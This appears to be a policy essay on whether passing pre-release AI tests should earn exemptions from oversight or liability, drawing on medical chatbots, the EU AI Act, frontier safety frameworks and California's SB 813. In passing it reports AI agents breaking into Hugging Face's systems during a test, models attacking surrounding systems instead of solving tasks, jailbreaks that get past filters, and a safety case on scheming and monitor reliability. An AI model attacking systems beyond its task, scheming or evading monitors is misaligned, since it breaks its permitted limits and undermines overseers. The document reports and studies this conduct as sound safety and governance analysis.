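# Whether testing AI systems before release justifies exempting them from oversight in use

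## Testing, oversight and what an exemption would mean

Developers usually test an AI system before release by measuring what it can do, having people attack it, and checking whether its protections hold. This is called pre-deployment evaluation. Oversight in use begins once people are using the system. It can include monitoring, incident reports, inspections, recalls, the rules of particular professions and industries, and lawsuits when something goes wrong.

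A legislature could respond to a good test result by freeing the system from later duties or its developer from liability. It could also treat the result as one input when deciding how strict later controls should be. Which response is justified depends largely on the kind of test and on what the exemption would remove.

### A medical chatbot from training to updates

AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that Google built to interview patients about their symptoms and suggest possible diagnoses. Its development roughly follows the six stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors. In these stages, developers gather data, train a general model on it, refine the model, build it into a product, deploy it, and then monitor and update it.

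The medical part comes late in that sequence. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, with no extra medical training. The team added instructions and surrounding software. The software keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of candidate diagnoses and a note of what is still missing, and it steers the conversation through five phases, from intake to a closing round of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the model, and AMIE is the system made up of that model, the instructions and the software.

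Test results for a model may not carry over to a system that uses it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured this in radiology. The researchers gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice questions under six conditions, which included answering from memory, with relevant evidence, with retrieved documents and with a very long prompt. Clinicians had defined which wrong answers were dangerous. On every safety measure, the condition accounted for more of the variation than the model's family did. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from a consultation, but the finding is a good reason to ask which configuration the testers ran.

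Companies often use a new AI system internally before they release it, for example to write code or analyze data. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, and that outsiders know little about them. People disagree about whether oversight should cover this stage. Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, applies once a company deploys a system, internally or externally. Article 2 of the Act gives that reading some support. It covers companies that put a system into service, and the Act's definition of that phrase includes supply for a company's own use.

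AMIE has moved from simulated consultations to a supervised study with 100 patients, which ran at a Boston clinic from April to November 2025. The next test is a randomized trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, which Google Research announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

Utah has a medical AI closer to ordinary use. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, a company whose AI handles 30-, 60- and 90-day refills of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed for chronic conditions. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) describes the program as the first in the country to authorize autonomous renewals of this kind.

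Systems also change after release. Developers retrain them on new material, connect them to new databases and fix faults that users find, so the version patients talk to can differ from the version testers saw. Testing therefore continues during use, and some oversight starts before release, as soon as a trial involves real people.

### The kinds of test

The most familiar kind of test is the capability evaluation, which measures how well a model performs a task. It often uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, like the 200 radiology questions. For a medical chatbot, evaluators check whether it knows enough medicine. For a general-purpose model, they also look for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out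 that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave. A red teamer might pose as a patient who wants opioids, or bury an alarming symptom in a long, irrelevant story. Because testers adapt as they go, they can find failures that fixed benchmarks miss. But the results depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

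Safeguard tests measure how well the protective layers around a model work, rather than what the model can do. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block harmful questions or answers. The tester then checks whether those layers stop a determined user, who may rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking steps. A chatbot that can work out a lethal dose may still be fit for release if its safeguards reliably keep that answer from someone in danger. A pass on those grounds is valid only while the safeguards stay in place and keep working.

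Simulation shows how a system handles a whole encounter without putting patients at risk. In earlier studies, AMIE interviewed trained actors in the format of medical students' practical exams and did about as well as primary care physicians, or better in some respects. The developers also had it practice on patients played by another AI. But actors are limited substitutes for real patients, who, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, vary in how they communicate, how much they understand about health and technology, how anxious they are and how urgent their problem is.

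Hence the supervised trial, in which real users meet the system while someone stands ready to step in. In the Boston study each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and a physician watched the conversation live on a shared screen. The physician had instructions to interrupt on any of four grounds:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
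- significant distress caused by the interaction
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Nobody had to interrupt any of the 100 conversations. When the researchers checked medical charts eight weeks later, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded assessors found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's treatment plans and the clinicians', though they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

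That is encouraging, within limits. The study excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, people who needed emergency care, people whose records did not list English as their primary language, and people who had only a phone to chat on. The supervising physician also spoke to every patient right after the chat, with instructions to correct any errors, so the chats may have contained mistakes even though none was interrupted. The result supports further use of AMIE with similar patients and a physician close by, but it is weak evidence about unsupervised use, such as by a teenager on a phone at night.

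A developer can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a specified context.

### The forms of oversight in use

Monitoring is the broadest form of oversight. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define it as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. They wrote the report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. They want monitoring because pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and because an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

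They sort monitoring into six categories. Applied to a prescription chatbot, these come out roughly as follows:

- **Functionality:** does it still renew the right drugs?
- **Operations:** does the service stay up?
- **Human factors:** can patients and pharmacists understand what it is doing?
- **Security:** can someone trick it into supplying drugs?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the rules that apply to it?
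- **Large-scale impacts:** is it good for people overall?

Testers can examine some of this before release, but effects on a whole population are much harder to examine until many people use the system.

What an audit can find also depends on who conducts it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares what different auditors can see. A company's own teams can inspect the model's internals and its training data. Trusted outside auditors get partial access, and regulators get partial or full access. Independent researchers and ordinary users see only the model's inputs and outputs, but they often notice behavior that controlled tests missed.

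Monitoring only produces information, while other forms of oversight exist to make somebody act. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which a system caused harm, which some regimes require by law. Inspection lets an authority demand documents or visit the premises. A recall takes a faulty system out of use. If a chatbot runs on the company's own servers, the company can do this simply by switching it off or going back to an earlier version. A company that has published its model's trained parameters for anyone to download cannot do the same, because it does not control the downloaded copies.

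Sector rules apply because of what a system does, whether or not it uses AI. A chatbot that diagnoses may be a medical device, and one that renews prescriptions does work that the law reserves for licensed people. Regulators are still developing some of these rules. The FDA (2026), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI and invited comment on both premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring.

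Liability applies after harm has occurred, through the courts, although the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful earlier. It is difficult to apply to AI because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, an injured person may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the company that built the application, the organization that deployed it and the user. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers are already lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these tools, on the ground that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If a proposal shields developers from liability, the doctor, the hospital or the patient bears the losses from a mistake instead.

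### A scale of exemptions

An exemption here means any legal relief that a developer or a system gets because of testing. These kinds of relief differ greatly.

| Relief | What a passed test changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approval | The regulator decides sooner, or accepts existing results in place of new tests | All duties after release |
| Fewer reports | The developer files less routine paperwork | Inspection, recall and liability |
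| Presumption of care | A court assumes the developer was careful until the injured person proves otherwise | The lawsuit, on harder terms for the injured person |
| Full defense | The developer defeats the lawsuit by proving that it met the testing standard | The regulator's own powers |
| Override of other laws | State or sector rules stop applying to the system | Whatever the overriding law itself requires |
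| No oversight | Nobody has a duty or a power to watch or correct the system | Nothing |

A full defense can protect a developer much more than a presumption does. Suppose a patient can show that the developer knew about a dangerous fault and ignored it. The patient can still win under a presumption, but under a full defense the developer's certificate may end the case before the court weighs that evidence, unless the law makes an exception. The order of the rows is only approximate, since overriding a weak rule may harm the public less than losing a strong claim in court.

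Few people defend the bottom row of the table. The current dispute is over how much relief developers should get for testing their systems. Laws that would protect certified developers in court belong around the middle.

European law already spares companies some duplicate work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets a product's compliance with the EU's separate cybersecurity law count toward the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The amended Act also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for AI in regulated products if the law for that sector protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. Neither provision exempts a company from a duty because its system scored well on a test.

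### Relief during testing and relief after passing

Exempting an AI system from regulation while its developer is testing it is easily confused with exempting it after it has passed its tests. The case for an exemption during testing is that a system in a laboratory cannot do the public much harm, and that heavy rules would slow down the work that finds faults. The case for an exemption after passing depends on the prediction that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. Someone can accept the first argument and still doubt this prediction.

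European law takes more or less that position. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or go into service, but it gives developers no credit afterwards for having tested. The preamble adds that a system that results from this work must still comply with the Act once it reaches the market or goes into service.

Even the room to test has a boundary. The last sentence of Article 2(8) takes testing in real-world conditions back out of the exclusion. That phrase means temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the law's requirements. For high-risk systems, the category that includes many medical uses, the EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the terms for such tests when they take place outside an officially supervised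 testing program:

- The developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval. Silence for 30 days counts as approval where national law permits.
- Participants must normally give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time.
- The test can last six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system decides.
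- The authority can inspect without warning, and the developer must report serious incidents and have a procedure for prompt recall.
- The developer is liable for any damage.

Most of the forms of oversight described above are on that list, and they apply to products not yet on sale. The July amendment extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. A European version of the Boston study would expose members of the public, so it would probably fall under Article 60 in addition to the ordinary law on testing medical devices. The earlier sessions with actors would probably stay inside the exclusion because they did not expose the public.

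Utah, by contrast, runs its Doctronic program as a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision while the government relaxes some rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic under a statute that permits "limited regulatory mitigation". Such agreements can include restitution to users, time to correct violations and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In return for the relaxed rules, Doctronic accepted safety checks, data privacy requirements and continuing reports to the state, as Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes.

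The state granted this relief during testing, though with real patients and real drugs, to learn how the system performs. On April 20, 2026, with most of the agreement's 12 months still to run, the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter that strongly recommended suspending the program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

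## How test results are used in release decisions

A Utah state office decided whether Doctronic's AI could start renewing prescriptions, but companies that develop frontier models usually decide for themselves whether to release them, under policies they wrote.

Such a policy is known as a frontier safety framework, in which a company names the severe dangers it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks began as voluntary promises but now have some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework,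 though it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which also requires a framework.

### From a named danger to a release

The steps are easiest to follow for a single danger. OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks are a good example because the company recently had to apply them at their highest level.

OpenAI first decides which dangers to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a danger only if AI could plausibly cause severe harm, tests can measure the ability involved, nobody could do the same thing with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks,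 and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's framework sets a very high threshold for harm. A medical chatbot that gave dozens of patients the wrong dose would fall far below it. OpenAI deals with lesser harms by other means, but a good result under this framework is no evidence about most of the mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

Next, the company sets a threshold by describing what a model would need to be able to do to pose the danger. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

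Most thresholds are verbal descriptions like these. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to a number for automated AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to plausibly double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If "effective" computing power (hardware and better algorithms combined) would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it is hard to make measurable.

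Testers then try to find out how close the model is to a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold below that level, which a model should trigger before it could become dangerous between rounds of tests. Testers also give the model tools and extra computing time, because its eventual users will. Tests that don't draw out a model's full ability can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its policy's public changelog that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result.

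The result determines which safeguards OpenAI must have. If a model is rated High, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before outside release, security against theft, and protection against the model's own unauthorized actions before large-scale internal use. If it is rated Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and under its own rules it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

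Finally, the company tests the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can therefore release a very dangerous model if it is satisfied with the safeguards.

The three companies differ in what they look for and in who decides:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misaligned models | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
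| Main response | Planned safeguards, and a public risk report every three to six months | Safeguards, and a safety case before outside release at the critical levels | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal "governance function" | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group |

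Anthropic's list doesn't include cyberattacks, so a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and at nothing else on these lists, would cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic. A law that gave credit for passing "the developer's framework" would therefore hold companies to different standards.

### When tests cannot rule a danger out

The simplest good result is that a model is clearly too weak to be dangerous. Developers have found it increasingly hard to get that result for the most capable models.

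Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because its tests no longer ruled out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this.

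Anthropic had outlined these protections in October 2024. Filters check questions and answers in real time, and slower monitoring looks for misuse the filters missed. Staff fix the system when someone finds a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Vetted users can get exceptions. Separate security controls protect the model's parameters from theft.

Earlier in May, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning is plausible, but the company revised the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

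In February 2026 Anthropic faced the difficulty again with Claude Opus 4.6, this time over whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic decided that it could not, but said that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain the risks of the model pursuing aims of its own and how it had reduced those risks. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

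In both cases, the company did more because it was unsure about a result. With Opus 4, most of the extra work was oversight in use, since filters and monitoring only matter once people have access to the model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a harder case, because the tests did find the danger.

The events that led OpenAI to pause some work on its model Astra began with an accident in the summer, when AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

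OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

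OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions with human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. On September 1, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, which no earlier model had reached.

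Tests of the safeguards and of the model's own conduct went better. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face accident, in which models got very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. With the usual safeguards off, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

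OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3 but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also placed automatic monitors that can stop a task while it is running on all outside use in which Astra operates tools. In November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model for vulnerability research, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

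Astra got the worst possible result for dangerous capability under the framework, and OpenAI relied on its safeguards to justify releasing it. In the jailbreak tests, the model failed to refuse about one in 12 forbidden requests, so the filters and monitors behind those refusals matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors read, is a less reliable guide to its behavior than Sol's was. A law that relaxed monitoring because Astra had been tested would remove part of what OpenAI relied on when it decided the release was safe enough.

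The release tests also came before some of the products built on the model. By September 29, OpenAI (2026) had updated the system card, its report on the model's test results, with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, when it suspected but had not confirmed that level, it stopped some training and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It then announced the confirmation and the safeguards together. OpenAI can reasonably say it followed the rule, and a critic can reasonably say it delayed applying the Critical label until the rule no longer had any effect. OpenAI is now revising the framework.

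### Who can delay a release

The Astra delay is a clear example of a company slowing down because of test results, and OpenAI says it made the decision itself. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

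METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that evaluates frontier models, reports that eight of the 12 companies with frameworks describe conditions under which they would halt development. But many of these promises leave the company wide discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often write that they "may consider" a pause, and that it is often unclear who could veto a release. They scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall has causes other than the newness of the field. The scores predate the 2026 revisions and cover only written commitments, so a company may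 behave better or worse than its score.

Competition makes it harder for developers to keep a promise to delay a release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to hold its own risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now commits to delaying a model that can automate AI research only if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other cases it may still delay, and says it would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on leading models. GovAI, a research organization, thinks on balance that it is better for Anthropic to admit these limits than to maintain promises it would not honor, but says the overall effect depends on how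 Anthropic applies the new policy and how its rivals react.

Google DeepMind also considers rival models. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This comparison can be a sensible basis for a release decision but is a poor one for legal relief, because the model may be dangerous in absolute terms, and it does not help the people harmed that a competitor's model could have done the same. Anthropic at least requires its board and the Trust to approve a risk report that depends heavily on this kind of comparison.

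Governments play a smaller part in release decisions. In May 2026 CAISI extended its voluntary testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements let government testers examine a model before release and tell the developer what they find, but don't give them the power to stop the release. Some proposed laws would give them that power. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, but its release-day overview mentions no government findings.

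The Trump administration announced plans to test frontier models before their public release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* welcomed government oversight as long overdue but objected to relying on a single laboratory check of a few models. The statement pointed out that CAISI's own report on monitoring calls for measurement after release. It also criticized plans for a working group that reportedly had seats only for government and industry.

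### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it externally releases a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. A safety case is an argument, so outsiders can check its reasoning as well as the test scores behind it.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that AMIE runs on. It covers scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic grasp of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these and so cannot cause such harm. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

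In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case as critically as they would if a release depended on it. They praised its clarity and the decision to publish it, but challenged both of its main premises.

They cited two accidents against the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software change sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved an AI or a saboteur, so they are only indirect evidence about scheming. But Google DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe damage, and in both cases it failed to stop a simple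 mistake.

The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked an ability than if it had it. Poor results on a narrow set of tasks are fairly good evidence of how a model does on those tasks, but weaker evidence that it lacks the general ability, because a model with the ability might also fail some of them. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

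Their broadest objection was that even excellent scores would not be enough, because scores describe a product at one moment. They argue that to justify deploying a system that could do severe harm, a developer also needs evidence about its own processes and organization, as is standard in aviation, nuclear power, cars and medical devices. For a prescription chatbot, that would include how the company looks for hazards, who checks an update before it goes out and whether anyone has the authority to switch the system off. This evidence is especially important for AI because developers are always trying to make their models more capable, and some of the abilities listed as missing in the safety case, such as situational awareness, would make the product better.

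Google DeepMind had anticipated some of the criticism. The reviewers report that the company listed several weaknesses in its paper's argument and called them important, but maintained that the conclusion would hold for the near future. The company's framework also partly answers the criticism about organization. Under it, a safety case is one input to a wider risk assessment, an internal body has to accept the remaining risk, and staff may revise the case as monitoring produces new information. The reviewers could not tell whether the published case had played any part in a real deployment decision or was only a research exercise. They had little contact with the company, so it may well have evidence about its organization that they never saw.

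That is a fair defense of Google DeepMind's conduct, but it helps regulators and courts less, because they cannot give a developer credit for evidence they have not seen. The reviewers propose controlled disclosure, in which the company shows confidential material to trusted outsiders.

At the current pace, a review like this would be difficult to complete before a release. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on this one, which covered only one round of criticism with no extended exchange. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

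## The view that passing a test should earn legal relief

Developers of frontier models mostly test their own systems and judge the results themselves. Some people who want outside experts to do more of this work propose offering companies legal protection in return. If a company let an independent body assess its AI system and the system passed, the company would become harder to sue.

In the United States, the main organization behind this idea is Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman described the bargain in Axios' *Bill spotlight*. A company volunteers to meet a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety, and an outside body checks that it does. In exchange, the company gets protection from some legal risk. Freedman said certified products would carry less risk than the industry standard, but "it doesn't mean there's no risk in the system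 anymore."

### From regulatory markets to a voluntary certificate

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an earlier version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government can withdraw the license of one that fails. Companies don't need to be rewarded with immunity, because the law requires them to take part.

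Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball later became a policy fellow at Fathom and, according to Axios, helped devise its certification scheme.

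In Ball's version, the reward replaces a legal requirement, so the case for it is strongest where a legislature can't or won't require outside testing. But Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law. It also describes a draft federal bill that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

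If the largest developers will accept compulsory audits, they don't need immunity as an incentive. But the Illinois law covers only large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It doesn't cover a startup that makes a prescription chatbot, and a legal reward might persuade that company to pay for an outside assessment.

### Certainty, speed and paying twice

Supporters also argue that companies need to know what they could be held liable for. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to protect some AI developers from lawsuits, state that unclear liability for AI errors "impedes the responsible integration of these beneficial technologies". A hospital that can't estimate what a chatbot's mistakes might cost it may decide not to use the chatbot, even if patients would be better off. A certificate that settles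 liability in advance would help, and makers of some federally approved medical devices already have similar protection.

How much certainty a company gets depends on the form of relief. When California considered a milder form, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that it might encourage additional lawsuits and make court proceedings more complex. It is odd to expect more lawsuits from a rule that helps defendants, but the worry about complexity is reasonable, because the two sides could spend days arguing about what the certificate covered and whether it was still valid. A complete defense gives companies much more certainty but leaves anyone they injure with much less recourse.

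A better argument is that AI tests go out of date quickly, and expert bodies could revise them without waiting for a vote. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so a statute that named ExploitBench as its cybersecurity test would provide no way to distinguish Astra from a stronger model. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told California legislators that technical requirements written into statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation".

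Fathom made the same case in a letter that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes. It called the proposed certifiers "dynamic institutions" and compared them to the private board that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. These are good examples of private experts writing standards that others adopt, but they are weaker support for legal relief, since a LEED certificate does not protect a builder from a lawsuit over a collapsed ceiling.

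Supporters also object to paying twice for the same assurance. Their modest argument is that a company with a thorough assessment for one authority shouldn't have to commission a nearly identical one for another. This is hard to dispute, and a legislature can fix it by letting authorities share reports. Their stronger argument is that a company that has paid for an assessment shouldn't also have to pay damages. But the assessment only makes an accident less likely, and damages compensate the people who are harmed when one happens anyway.

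### How California's bill lost its shield

California came closest to testing the stronger form of this view. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), Senate Bill 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. By late March 2025 it had become an AI bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. Its sponsor was Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifiers.

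Under the March text, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a full defense (legally, an affirmative defense) except in cases of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), prepared for an April 29 hearing, describes the protection as "near total immunity" and objects to it at length. The protection applied to the certified product, so it covered any company that used the product as well as the developer that had earned the certificate. The analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed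 a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

Much of the objection is that legal relief would weaken the incentive to take care. A company that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to keep looking for faults, but with a certificate it has much less reason to do more than the certifier requires. According to the analysis, a company using a certified product would even have a reason *not* to look, because knowledge of a danger might help someone prove intentional harm. The rest of the objection is that injured people would bear losses they weren't responsible for.

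The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such lawsuits, objected that a court can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards.

A company can point to a certifier's standards in its defense if they are good, but the injured person should be able to argue that they are poor.

Supporters argued that a certified company would still be under pressure to take care, because the certifier understood AI better than most juries and could act before anyone was hurt. The certifier's plan had to cover practices before and after release, the incidents that developers must report to it, and the updates that would require a new certificate. The certifier also had to withdraw the certificate from a product that no longer met its requirements. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that the bill would push companies to "identify, monitor, and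 mitigate known, foreseeable risks".

That is a reasonable reply if the certifier watches closely, but it doesn't help the pedestrian's family. The defense depended on whether the product had a certificate at the time of the injury. Three advocacy groups pointed out that the defense would apply even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, even though it would have given the companies they represent near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" lacked objective criteria, and TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established standards bodies.

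In response to the analysis, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. Companies that only used the product lost their protection. The injured person could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This version would have changed fairly little, because the injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case.

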